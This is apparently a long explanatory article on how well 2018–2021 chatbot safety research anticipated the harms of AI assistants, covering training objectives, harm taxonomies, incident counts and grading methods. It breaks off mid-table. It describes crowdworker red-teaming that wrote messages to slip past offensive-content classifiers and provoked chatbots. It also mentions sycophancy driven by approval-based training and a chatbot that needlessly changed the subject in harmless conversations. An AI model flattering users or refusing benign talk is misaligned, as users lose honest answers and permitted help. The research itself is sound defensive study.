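# How well chatbot safety research of 2018 to 2021 anticipated the harms of AI assistants

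## Open-domain chatbots before 2022 and the assistants that replaced them

An open-domain chatbot is a program that converses about anything, without a set task to complete. Between about 2018 and 2021, groups at Microsoft, Google, Facebook and several universities built such chatbots out of neural networks, and some of the same people wrote about how the chatbots might harm their users. In this dialogue safety research, they defined kinds of harmful behaviour, provoked it in tests and tried to train it away. In November 2022, OpenAI released the assistant ChatGPT. An assistant is a large language model (a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) that is trained further to follow instructions and offered to the public as a general helper.

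Whether the earlier researchers foresaw the later harms depends partly on how similar the older chatbots are to the assistants that replaced them. The two have much the same underlying network, but they differ in the goal of the last stage of training and in how people use them.

### Trained to sound like people

Developers trained these chatbots on text from social media. Microsoft's *DialoGPT* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) used 147 million conversation-like exchanges from Reddit comment chains. Google trained Meena, which had 2.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), on 40 billion words of public conversation (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020, *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*). Facebook first trained BlenderBot, released in versions of up to 9.4 billion parameters, on 1.5 billion Reddit comments (Roller, Dinan and colleagues, 2020, *Recipes for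 building an open-domain chatbot*).

Adiwardana and colleagues treated an online discussion as a tree of messages. Any path down the tree is a conversation, and each message on the path becomes a "response" to the turns before it, up to seven of them. That gave 867 million pairs of context and response. The model's job was to predict the response, one fragment of a word at a time. If $x$ is the conversation so far and $y$ the reply a person really wrote, training of this kind minimises

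$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

so the penalty grows whenever the model gave a low probability to the next piece of the human reply. The sum contains no term for whether the reply was true, or whether it did the other person any good. Developers could only influence such things through the choice of text. Google removed messages that a commercial classifier flagged as potentially offensive. Facebook added a second, shorter round of training (fine-tuning) on dialogues that paid crowdworkers had written to display personality, knowledge and empathy. This was still imitation, though of better-behaved people.

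These chatbots were trained to imitate human conversation, and researchers evaluated them on how well they conversed. For Meena, human judges marked whether each reply made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. The score was the average of the two percentages. Meena scored 79%, compared with 86% for people and 48% for DialoGPT. Versions of Meena that were better at predicting human replies also scored higher, and the correlation was so strong that Adiwardana and colleagues thought better prediction alone might bring the score to human level. Roller and colleagues showed judges two conversations and asked "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" and "Which speaker sounds more human?" BlenderBot beat Meena by 75% to 25% on the first question and 65% to 35% on the second.

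These measures could reward answers that would later look like faults. In the instructions for scoring Meena, the example of a good reply to someone who loves tennis is "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" This is a false claim for a chatbot to make about itself, but it counted as specific and therefore as good. Judges were supposed to mark factual errors as not making sense, if they noticed them.

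The chatbots' limitations also limited the harm they could do. BlenderBot took in at most 128 tokens of context, roughly a hundred words. *There is no rose without a thorn* (2022) lists BlenderBot's weaknesses, including forgetting the earlier conversation, echoing the user's remarks and giving wrong information. One variant could look up a sentence in a stored copy of Wikipedia before replying. None of the three systems could send a message or buy anything.

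Few members of the public ever used the open-domain chatbots built before 2022. Microsoft and Facebook published their models for other researchers to run, but Google did not release Meena. *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?* (2022) left out Meena for that reason, and reports that BlenderBot took about 30 seconds per reply on the experimenters' computer. Exceptions included Microsoft's XiaoIce, a commercial companion on the Chinese network Weibo. But most of the evidence about how these systems behaved came from short sessions with crowdworkers and company volunteers. The Google team collected 100 free-form conversations for each version of Meena it tested this way.

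### Trained to be preferred

An assistant is first trained on the same kind of prediction, but at a much larger scale. GPT-3, the OpenAI model behind the first instruction-following systems, had 175 billion parameters, about 67 times as many as Meena. The training text was also broader. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic trained models mostly on web pages and books, with some computer code, and gave them a context of 8,192 tokens, 64 times BlenderBot's. A model trained this way can draft a contract or debug a program as well as chat.

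It will not reliably do so on request, however, because the likeliest continuation of a question on a web page may be another question. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the remedy that became standard. They hired about 40 contractors and turned GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote examples of good answers to a range of requests, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This step used about 13,000 prompts and was imitation again.
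2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. From these rankings, on some 33,000 prompts, the researchers trained a separate reward model, which takes an answer and returns a single number predicting how much a contractor would like it.
3. The language model then produced answers to a further 31,000 prompts, and an algorithm adjusted it toward the answers to which the reward model gave high numbers.

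The second and third steps, training from human feedback, had a large effect. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times bigger.

The move from chatbots to assistants changed the training target from the reply a stranger on Reddit would probably have posted to the reply a rater would pick. Facebook's researchers had also asked people to pick between systems, but they used the choices to grade models and settle design questions, whereas OpenAI used such choices to train its model. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". Raters may pick an answer because it is right, or because it reads well and they cannot check it.

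What people wanted from the system had also changed. When the contractors sorted requests from OpenAI's customers, 45.6% asked the model to generate text and only 8.4% were chat. Developers in 2020 had treated conversation as the product, but these customers mostly used it to request something else.

Askell and colleagues also included safety in their specification for an assistant, which was to be "helpful, honest, and harmless". They asked that a harmless assistant refuse to help build a bomb and take care when its advice might have serious consequences. Their example of dishonesty was a model that implies it can book a flight when it is only imitating somebody who could. That example has dated, because assistants have since gained memory that lasts beyond a conversation and tools with which to act, and they can now book flights.

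### The texts to be judged

Four texts form the core of dialogue safety research:

- November 2017, published in 2018: Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2017), in *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, survey bias, inputs designed to confuse a model, privacy, safety, the particular risks of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and the difficulty of reproducing results.
- August 2019: Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, have crowdworkers write offensive messages that slip past an automatic detector, then retrain the detector on them.
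- October 2020: Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, have crowdworkers goad chatbots into offensive replies, and compare ways of preventing such replies.
- July 2021: Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, sort the dangers into three "effects" and offer a framework and a set of tests for deciding whether to release a model.

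Four more come from neighbouring fields, where people were thinking about language models in general or about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend:

- March 2021: Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, catalogue what can go wrong when a language model's objective differs from what people wanted, including the gaming of a badly specified goal.
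- September 2021: Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, explains for general readers how training on human approval might produce a "sycophant", a model that pursues approval for itself.
- December 2021: Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, draw up a harm taxonomy, an ordered list of the kinds of harm the technology may cause.
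- December 2021: Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, teach GPT-3 to answer questions by using a text-based web browser, and train it from human feedback.

How well the research anticipated the harms of assistants depends on which group of texts is considered. Nakano and colleagues had given a model access to a browser, and Cotra had named sycophancy more than a year before ChatGPT. Pooling the eight texts would credit chatbot researchers with foresight that belonged to other people. Comparing the two groups is also somewhat unfair to the chatbot researchers, because three of the four neighbouring texts appeared after the last core text, when GPT-3 had been available for over a year.

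Emily Dinan of Facebook AI Research co-wrote three of the four core papers, and much of the testing used BlenderBot, which her colleagues there had built. Any verdict on the field therefore depends heavily on what that group found urgent.

The developers of assistants knew both literatures. Ryan Lowe, who co-wrote the 2017 survey, later helped lead the InstructGPT project. Yet when Ouyang and colleagues review the harms of language models, they cite the first three core texts together in a single sentence, as examples of risks in one specific area of use, and refer readers to Weidinger and colleagues for a thorough review. OpenAI's paper of early 2022 thus treated dialogue as a special case. Assistants also combine two kinds of dialogue system that Henderson and colleagues had distinguished, those with a task, such as technical support, and those without. Henderson and colleagues ran their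 experiments on the second kind but expected much of their discussion to apply to the first as well.

Dinan and colleagues named three harms in a 2021 paper that can also be traced in later AI assistants. The Instigator effect occurs when the system itself produces harmful content, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay did. The Yea-sayer effect occurs when the system agrees with harmful content from the user or responds badly to it. It is also called the Eliza effect, after an early chatbot that turned users' own words back on them. The Impostor effect occurs when the system gives unsafe advice in a safety-critical situation, such as when a user asks about medication or talks of self-harm.

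Dinan and colleagues thought the Instigator effect was common to all programs that generate text, but that the Yea-sayer and Impostor effects were specific to conversation, because whether a reply like "I agree with you!" is harmful depends on the message it answers. They also noted that none of the usual measures of chatbot quality, such as human-likeness and engagingness, directly took safety into account.

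### From Tay to agents

The main events run as follows:

- March 2016: Microsoft launches Tay and shuts it down over its offensive posts.
- November 2019 to April 2020: DialoGPT, Meena and BlenderBot appear.
- January 2021: the Korean chatbot Luda goes offline after complaints about hate speech, and faces accusations of exposing personal data.
- July 2021: Dinan and colleagues publish their three effects.
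- March 2022: OpenAI describes InstructGPT.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- September 2026: OpenAI launches Dots, personal agents that work without supervision for long stretches.

An agent is a model that acts through tools as well as producing text. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each Dot, OpenAI's personal agent, has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and keeps working after the user closes the chat, but asks for approval before sensitive actions. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, debugging computer systems and making travel arrangements among its jobs.

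The number of users has grown just as fast. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports that OpenAI counted more than a billion active users by July, less than four years after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), from the end of September, gives a figure of 1.2 billion a week. The company gave reporters much the same number around the start of December and added that over 100 million people pay, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which also includes the February figure. These figures probably overstate the number of separate people. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that OpenAI's own research acknowledges that one person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once.

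Even if the number of users is discounted generously, no test from 2020 could represent use on this scale. Xu and colleagues collected 5,784 conversations between crowdworkers and chatbots, a large effort for its time. A failure that seriously harmed one user in a million each week would very likely not have appeared in any of them, but among 1.2 billion users it would harm 1,200 people every week.

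## What counts as anticipating a harm

The people who built early chatbots expected them to do some harm, but how much credit they deserve depends on how far their work on each harm went. A test that measures a harm deserves more credit than a brief mention of it, because developers can run the test on later models but can do almost nothing with the mention.

### Five levels of anticipation

| Level | What the authors did | Test |
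|---|---|---|
| Mentioned | Named the harm somewhere in the text | Would a reader who knows only the later harm recognise it in a sentence of the old text? |
| Classified | Gave the harm its own entry and a definition | Could a stranger use the definition to sort new cases in and out? |
| Explained | Described how the harm comes about | Does the explanation imply when the harm should grow or shrink? |
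| Measured | Ran a procedure that gives a number for a real system | Could another group run it on a later system and compare the results? |
| Acted upon | Changed a system, or a decision to release it, because of the harm | What would have been different without the warning? |

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, covered some harms more fully than others. They mention exam cheating in a single sentence at the end of a passage on scams and impersonation. They classify damage to the market for creative work, giving it its own entry for text or melodies different enough from an original to escape copyright law but similar enough to replace it. They explain the environmental harm from running models. Amazon and Nvidia had attributed 80 to 90% of machine-learning workloads to running models rather than training them. Weidinger and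 colleagues infer that the harm will depend on how widely people use the models and may exceed the harm from training, a prediction that can be checked later.

"Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" (2021) reports no measurements of its own. Its numbers come from other research, such as the finding that GPT-3 linked "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23% of test cases. A field can therefore have measured a harm that a particular paper only describes, so a verdict has to make clear whether it applies to the field or to the paper.

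Claims that developers acted on a harm need the closest look, because they may have acted on a related harm instead. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran ten moderation tools on 68 documented failures of chatbots and similar text systems. Perspective, a tool for detecting toxic comments, flagged 7 of them, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 8. Developers had acted mostly on a different harm from the most common one in the collection, which was false or invented information. A filter cannot detect that without facts to check against.

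Work on a harm does not always move through the levels in order. A developer can filter out abuse without any theory of why models produce it, and researchers can measure a problem for years without changing anything. A harm can also remain at the first level long after it has become familiar. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort complaints about AI on Reddit. One of the concepts the model extracted was "sycophancy and excessive agreement", yet none of the 47 subcategories in the finished scheme has sycophancy in its name.

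### Records, forecasts and exclusions

Weidinger and colleagues, a team at the AI company DeepMind, list 21 risks in six areas. For most of them they invent a short exchange, such as one in which a model poses as a qualified therapist, and then describe the problem and the evidence. They also label every risk. "Observed" means that the problem is well documented and needs a remedy. "Anticipated" means that somebody still has to establish how likely it is and in what circumstances it matters. The labels fall very unevenly:

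| Area | Observed | Anticipated |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | 4 | 0 |
| Information hazards, such as leaked secrets | 1 | 2 |
| Misinformation | 3 | 0 |
| Malicious uses | 0 | 4 |
| Human-computer interaction | 1 | 2 |
| Automation, access and environment | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 10 |

More than half of the list is therefore a record of what researchers had already seen by the summer of 2021, when the team finished work. The labels are rough, though. One "observed" risk is that a model leads its users into unethical or illegal acts. The evidence is that GPT-3 did barely better than chance at matching virtues to descriptions of behaviour, but the experiment recorded no such acts by users. Disinformation is labelled "anticipated", although the paper describes how bots swamped an American consultation on internet regulation in 2017. That label is defensible because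 the bots were not large language models. But anyone who scores the paper by its labels relies on many judgements of this kind.

Weidinger and colleagues also say what they leave out. They exclude

- risks that depend on capabilities several years away;
- risks that depend on superintelligence;
- risks that depend on specific applications;
- risks from models that combine language with images, robotics or other domains;
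- harm done in training a model, such as poor working conditions for the people who label data.

Suppose, generously, that all 21 risks listed by Weidinger and colleagues later came true. The paper then scores 21 out of 21 if every listed risk counts, but 10 out of 21 if only forecasts count. The lower score excludes all three misinformation risks, though false information turned out to be among the most common failures of assistants. Weidinger and colleagues knew about it because it was already happening, so listing it was not foresight, even though a developer could still use the knowledge.

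Counting each of the five exclusions as one miss gives 21 out of 26, or 81%. Counting only the forecasts and the same five misses gives 10 out of 15, or 67%. These percentages are rough, since an excluded class may contain one harm or fifty. Real events are a better measure. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) sorted 499 publicly reported incidents by what the system produced. Text accounted for 219 of them, and images, video, audio or a mixture for the other 280. A taxonomy of risks from text-producing models can cover at most 44% of the incidents if all 499 count, but up to 100% if the other 280 are excluded. The choice of rule therefore changes the 2021 paper's maximum possible coverage by 56 percentage points.

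How to count a harm that a paper explicitly excludes depends on whether the grader is judging one paper or the whole field. For one paper, the grader should report exclusions separately from misses, because an author who openly sets a harm aside has not overlooked it. For the field, the grader should count a harm as missed if every paper leaves it to other work, even though no single paper overlooked it.

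Some exclusions also contain forecasts. Leaving out a risk because the capability is years away means predicting when the capability will arrive, and that prediction can be wrong. Nakano and colleagues published their web-browsing model in the same month as the taxonomy. Browsing was a step toward the independent agents of 2026, though still far from them. The taxonomy's exclusion of specific applications doesn't excuse a gap about chatbots, because one of its six areas covers conversational agents.

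### Forecasts that can fail

One of the 21 risks is "disseminating false or misleading information". Any false statement a model makes fits this description. The entry could not have turned out wrong, so its accuracy is little evidence of foresight.

Events could more easily contradict their claims about employment. They cite a projection by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics that the number of customer-service workers would fall by 2029 while demand for translators would rise rapidly. They also judge the risk of widespread unemployment to be relatively low in the short to medium term, and suspect that the greater danger is a growing share of badly paid jobs, such as checking a model's output.

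The difference can be put as a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{the author foresaw the harm})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{the author did not})}$$

A match between old text and a later harm is stronger evidence of foresight the more likely the match is if the text anticipated the harm than if it did not. A category that covers everything would match almost any harm in either case, so its matches are not evidence of foresight. A practical way to estimate how likely a match is without foresight is to invent harms that never happened and try to match those as well. A category that fits the invented harms as easily as the real ones deserves no credit for anticipating the real ones.

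### Hindsight bias

People tend to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once they know it. This hindsight bias can distort the reading of old warnings in two ways. It can make a passing remark look like a forecast. The sentence about exam cheating now seems to predict the trouble schools and universities have had with assistants, but it gave no scale or cause, and cheating had no entry of its own. Hindsight can also make an omission look negligent. Many users grieved when companies withdrew a chatbot they had grown attached to, which seems obvious now, but Rowe and colleagues found no direct equivalent of that harm in any of the expert taxonomies they reviewed.

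The RealHarm experiment shows how much knowing the outcome may help. Alongside the ten moderation tools, Le Jeune and colleagues tested general-purpose language models as moderators. GPT-4o caught 61 of the 68 failures, and Perspective caught 7. But the researchers had given GPT-4o a list of ten hazards drawn from their own review of such failures, and nobody had that list before the failures happened. The list does not explain the entire gap, because GPT-4o was also a far larger model and could read the whole conversation at once.

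The main defence against biased grading is to write down the later harm, and the rule for matching it, before opening the old text. For example, people sent magazines so many AI-written stories that the editors could not cope, and several magazines closed their online submissions. Li and colleagues say they found this harm in none of the earlier literature they reviewed. A strict rule might require an early text to name both the flood of machine-written material and the burden on whoever has to sort it. Weidinger and colleagues meet only the first requirement. They describe how academic publishers withdrew 120 computer-generated papers in 2014 and expect that better models would make such fakes harder to detect, but they do not mention the burden on editors. Under a loose rule, such as "AI text harms creative work", their entry on creative economies is a full match. Both rules are reasonable,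 so a grader who picks one after reading the passage will tend to pick the one that gives the expected answer.

Rowe and colleagues had a language model build a scheme of harms from the Reddit posts, without showing it any expert taxonomy. Two researchers then compared the scheme with the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large collection of risks from academic and industry sources. The scheme fully covered 13 of them, partly covered 8 and missed 3, including the centralisation of power. The model's training data probably included such taxonomies, so the scheme was not fully independent of them, but the researchers could not adjust the list of harms to suit the comparison.

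A second reader also helps. Two members of Rowe's team independently judged whether the labels on 60 posts were right, and they agreed in only 72% of cases even though they had written definitions. Old research papers are less chaotic than Reddit posts, but one reader's judgment about whether a passage anticipated a harm should still be given a wide margin of error.

The grader must also count warnings about harms that did not occur. An author who lists enough dangers will be right about some of them, and someone who starts from the harms of 2026 and looks back for warnings about them will miss the warnings that were wrong.

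### How much attention a harm received

A harm can appear in every list and still get hardly any attention. Emphasis is the share of attention that a body of work gives to a harm:

$$\text{emphasis on } h = \frac{n_h}{\sum_k n_k}$$

Here $n_h$ is the number of entries, pages, experiments or other countable units that the work devotes to harm $h$, and the sum runs over all harms. Comparing this share with the harm's share of recorded incidents gives a first idea of whether researchers worried about the right harms.

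Estimates of how much attention a paper gives each harm depend heavily on the unit counted. Weidinger and colleagues split each of their areas into three or four risks, so every area receives either 14% or 19% of the entries. Malicious use gets 19%, which is very close to its share of recorded incidents, but that figure reflects how evenly the list is divided and doesn't measure how much they worried about misuse.

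Larger collections make the count more meaningful. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares three of them. It takes the risks identified by developers from model cards, the documentation that accompanies models on the sharing site Hugging Face. The risks identified by researchers come from the MIT repository, which held 967 risks from 43 frameworks. Actual events come from the AI Incident Database, where contributors submit news reports of harm and volunteer editors group them by incident. The database contained 869 incidents by January 2025.

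The developers turned out to have written very little. Of 461,181 model cards, 64,116 had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections held nothing of substance, usually because the developer had never filled in the template. The remaining 9,668 cards gave 37,401 mentions of risks, many of them copied from one card to the next. Rao and colleagues sorted all three collections into the same seven categories. The results for four of them were:

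| Category | Incidents | Researchers' risks | Developers' risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 22% | 17% | 4% |
| Misinformation | 13% | 6% | 10% |
| Privacy and security | 8% | 12% | 3% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 2% | 7% | 0.6% |

The developers gave 44% of their attention to discrimination and toxic content, which account for 27% of incidents, and 37% to technical limitations, which account for 24%. Researchers gave 18% of their attention to economic, social and environmental harm, which accounts for 4% of incidents.

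Rao and colleagues call the shortfalls in attention to malicious use and misinformation blind spots. Where researchers paid more attention to a harm than the incidents would warrant, as with overreliance, Rao and colleagues call the research forward-looking, reasoning that slow harms take longer to reach the news. Each reading is plausible, but if both are accepted, no amount of attention to a harm can count as too much. Extra attention shows foresight only if incidents later increase enough to justify it.

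The researchers' shortfall on malicious use is also less certain than it looks. People labelled the researchers' risks by hand, but GPT-4o labelled the incidents. When Rao and colleagues checked GPT-4o against the human labels, the two agreed 83% of the time. The largest group of disagreements was 32 risks that GPT-4o put under malicious use and people put elsewhere. Rao and colleagues consider many of these defensible. Even so, 32 out of 967 is about three percentage points, and a similar bias in the incident labels would account for more than half of the five-point gap, unless errors in the other direction cancelled it out. An error of that size could not explain the developers' 4%.

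### What the records of harm leave out

The share of incidents attributed to malicious use depends heavily on which systems a study includes. Rao's 869 incidents involve AI of every kind, including warehouse robots. Li and colleagues took the same database and a similar one, kept only the incidents in which generative AI was at fault, and found malicious use in 198 of 499, or 40%. Much of this involved deepfakes, used for impersonation, scams and pornography made without the subject's consent. Malicious use was the most common failure in systems that produce images, audio or video, while text systems often failed by hallucination, presenting false statements as fact. Le Jeune and colleagues, who included only text conversations, attribute 15% of their incidents to intentional abuse and classify more than a third as misinformation. The text-only figures are more relevant to judging chatbot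 research, because chatbots such as BlenderBot could not produce deepfake videos.

Incident databases miss some harms by design. Li and colleagues point out that both of their sources define an incident as a single event. Such databases may never record the harm to a person who gradually comes to depend on a chatbot or slowly loses the habit of thinking a problem through. Other harms go unreported because journalists prefer sensational stories that are easy to understand, companies have little reason to report faults they find in development, and some people hide their use of AI at work or in class. Definitions also affect the totals. Rowe and colleagues put the AI Incident Database at over 1,600 reports in 2026 and the OECD's monitor, which uses language models to search the news, at over 17,000.

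RealHarm has a narrower filter. Le Jeune and colleagues reviewed more than 700 incidents but kept only those with credible evidence of what the system had written, and only if the failure could hurt the organisation that deployed it. In almost 90% of cases, the main damage was to that organisation's reputation. This filter favours embarrassing replies, because people who were flattered into a bad decision or who used an assistant to commit fraud rarely publish the transcript. The collection is useful for comparing early chatbots with later assistants, and includes Tay and a version of BlenderBot that called a Dutch politician a terrorist. But Le Jeune and colleagues warn against treating its 68 conversations as a quantitative benchmark.

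Rowe and colleagues looked for harms that never make the news. They took 5.7 million posts written on 1,000 Reddit forums between January 2025 and June 2026, and used a language model to pick out 575,000 about harm from AI. Of these, 19,100 concerned addiction, dependence and overreliance and 2,087 concerned political disinformation, a ratio of about nine to one. The order is reversed in Rao's incident data, where overreliance and loss of agency make up 2% of incidents and disinformation, surveillance and large-scale influence make up 7%. The categories do not match exactly, but a difference this large probably reflects who reports the harms.

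Reddit also has gaps, since its users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. Over 70% of the posts describe harm to the person writing, so they capture dependence well but propaganda badly, because few people can tell that propaganda has misled them. The 575,000 posts were also loosely selected. In a check of 100 posts, about 30% of those that the model had flagged were not about AI harm, and 45% of all the posts have a label for user frustration, which includes complaints about subscription prices.

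These sources err in different directions, so a harm that ranks high in all of them is probably a large one. False information ranks high in all of them. It accounts for more than a third of the cases in RealHarm and 13% of Rao's incidents, and users complain of hallucinations and other inaccuracies in 16% of the Reddit posts. Dependence doesn't rank high in every source, and the evidence for its importance comes mainly from users themselves.

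### Why later risk lists cannot grade the early work

The researchers' column in Rao's comparison draws on the MIT repository, which dates from 2024 and which its compilers keep updating. The column therefore mixes early warnings with descriptions of harms that had already occurred, and it can't be used to grade the research done before ChatGPT. For example, one entry that Rao and colleagues quote, about realistic pictures of people who do not exist, adds that such identities are already in use for malicious purposes. That entry describes an existing harm, so it doesn't count as a forecast.

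The repository's compilers began with the 2021 taxonomy of Weidinger and colleagues, adjusted it and added a seventh category for the failures and limitations of AI systems. Sorting incidents into these categories will also make the 2021 taxonomy appear to cover them well, partly because every incident has to go into one of them. Rao and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried a later DeepMind scheme that lacks the seventh category. Technical faults that fit no category ended up under representation and toxicity, which grew to over 62% of the developers' risks.

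A fair assessment of the early work would use only texts finished before November 2022, and would consider where researchers spent their effort as well as which harms they listed. Experiments take more work than entries in a table, so they are better evidence of what a group found urgent. In dialogue safety research, the large crowdworker experiments of 2019 and 2020 both dealt with offensive language.

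## Offensive output and leaked private data

Chatbot researchers had good reason to start with offensive language, because it had already forced Microsoft to withdraw a product. The company launched Tay on Twitter in March 2016 to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24, after its Chinese chatbot XiaoIce had attracted about 40 million users. Within a day Tay was posting racist and antisemitic messages, including praise for Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft said it had built filters and run user studies and stress tests before the launch, and blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability it had overlooked.

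Tay became the model for the Instigator effect, in which the system itself produces harmful content. In some cases, the harm depends on the audience. Dinan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that read out a news story about Santa Claus being dead, which is harmful only if a child is listening.

Henderson and colleagues traced Tay's slurs to the content it had learned from. This explanation is more compatible with Microsoft's account of an attack than it seems, because Tay learned from users, so attackers could supply its training data.

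The Korean chatbot Luda, which the company ScatterLab presented as a 20-year-old student, repeated people's words more directly. It attracted more than 750,000 users in under a month, then drew complaints in January 2021 about racist, homophobic and ableist replies. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*, South Korea's data protection regulator found that ScatterLab had trained Luda on 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users of its other apps. Luda picked its replies from a database of 100 million real messages by women in their twenties, so its bigoted replies were probably messages that real people had once sent to somebody else.

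Henderson and colleagues had measured how much offensive language such data contains. They ran an automatic detector over four dialogue collections often used for training. It classed 3.6% of Twitter messages and 4.5% of messages from political forums on Reddit as offensive, but only 0.13% of a technical-support collection, where it had at first misclassified talk of "killing" a computer process as hate speech. They then trained chatbots on the Twitter data and found that the amount of offensive language in the replies depended on how the replies were generated. When a chatbot picked words at random, in proportion to their predicted probability, the detector flagged 4.1% of its replies, about the same as in the data. When it searched for the most probable reply instead, the detector flagged 0.2%.

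### Training a detector by attacking it

Keeping offensive language out of a chatbot requires something that can recognise it, and the detectors of the time were easy to fool. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, adapted a routine from software security:

1. Build a classifier, a program that here sorts messages into safe and offensive. Theirs learned from comments by Wikipedia editors, about a tenth of them offensive.
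2. Have crowdworkers attack it. They earned a point for each message that they found offensive but the classifier passed as safe. The standard was whether a message would be "ok to send in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online".
3. Retrain the classifier on the successful attacks.
4. Repeat. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the latest version.

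Over three rounds, crowdworkers wrote 3,000 messages meant to get offensive content past a classifier. For comparison, crowdworkers also wrote 3,000 offensive messages without a classifier to beat. About 18% of the comparison messages contained obscenities, compared with 2.6% of the first-round attacks and 1.2% of the third-round attacks. The attackers had turned to negation, figures of speech such as "snakes hiding in the grass", and remarks that are offensive only to someone who knows certain facts about the world.

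The researchers scored each classifier by combining its precision $P$, the share of flagged messages that really are offensive, with its recall $R$, the share of offensive messages that it flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The final classifier scored 67.6 out of 100 on attacks from all three rounds, compared with 41.8 for a classifier trained on the same number of ordinary offensive messages. The extra training lowered the score on the original Wikipedia comments from 83.3 to 78.0. Crowdworkers found each new version harder to beat, but they still found a thousand messages per round that got past it. The process made the classifier more robust, but it didn't show that attackers would eventually stop finding such messages.

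### Three ways to keep a chatbot polite

A year later, Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers attack the chatbots themselves, and compared several remedies. The obvious one was to remove offensive text before training, which they tried in two ways. They dropped every Reddit example in which a classifier flagged either the reply or the message before it, which left 70% of the data. Separately, they dropped every author who had more than 12% of their posts flagged, which left 30%. In small models with 400 million parameters, removing individual examples cut the share of flagged replies from 15.9% to 5.8%. Removing authors discarded far more data but cut the share only to 11.1%, because many generally civil people are sometimes rude.

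Another weakness of filtering is that a model trained without examples of abuse has not learned how to answer it, and may copy it. People are often abusive to chatbots. Xu and colleagues cite research in which profanity rose almost 30-fold when people talked to Cleverbot instead of another person.

They therefore tried keeping the offensive messages and changing the replies. In one training example, the reply to "I hate everyone. Acceptable?" was "I accept that I hate you too." They replaced it with a suggestion to talk about Party City, an American chain of party shops. A model trained on enough such examples changes the subject on its own.

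A classifier outside the model can do the same job. It checks the user's message and the chatbot's draft reply, and if it flags either one, the system sends a stock response or changes the subject. The chatbot doesn't need retraining, but anyone who downloads the model can run it without the classifier.

To compare the remedies, the researchers took 180 conversations in which crowdworkers had tried to provoke chatbots, and had each system write the next reply. Three people then judged whether each reply was safe:

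| System | Replies judged safe |
|---|---|
| BlenderBot (2.7 billion parameters) without a remedy | 55.0% |
| BlenderBot trained to change the subject | 68.3% to 78.3%, depending on the version |
| BlenderBot with a classifier from the 2019 project | 78.2% |
| BlenderBot with a newer classifier | 87.2% |
| BlenderBot with a classifier also trained on attacks on chatbots | 94.4% |

The table omits data filtering because the researchers tested it only on the small models, with automatic scoring. On Reddit conversations, banning a list of words lowered the share of flagged replies only from 10.0% to 9.1% or 7.9%, depending on the list, because insults don't always contain rude words.

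The best system was about as engaging as the original BlenderBot, and it changed the subject in only 0.3% of its replies in ordinary conversation. The trained-in remedy was cruder. One version that the researchers chose for human evaluation changed the subject in response to 66% of Reddit conversations, although their filter had found something offensive in only about 30% of Reddit examples, so it must have avoided many harmless conversations. Judges who chatted with it politely could not notice this, because it never changed the subject in those conversations. The Reddit result was an early measurement of the needless refusals that users of assistants would later complain about.

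The 94.4% figure probably overstates safety in public use. Crowdworkers wrote those 180 conversations while attacking other chatbots, so they could not adapt their tactics to the new defence. The 2019 attackers, who could adapt, got past every version they faced.

### How little the detectors caught

In 2021, Dinan and colleagues turned this work into tests that any developer could run. A chatbot receives 180 inputs in each of four settings, and three tools check its replies: a list of offensive words, the classifier from the 2019 project and the toxicity detector Perspective. The researchers took the inputs from pleasant chat between crowdworkers, posts on Twitter, plainly offensive messages and the provocative conversations of 2020. For each setting, this is the percentage of replies that at least one tool flagged:

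| Input | Small BlenderBot | Larger BlenderBot | DialoGPT | GPT-2 | Kuki |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
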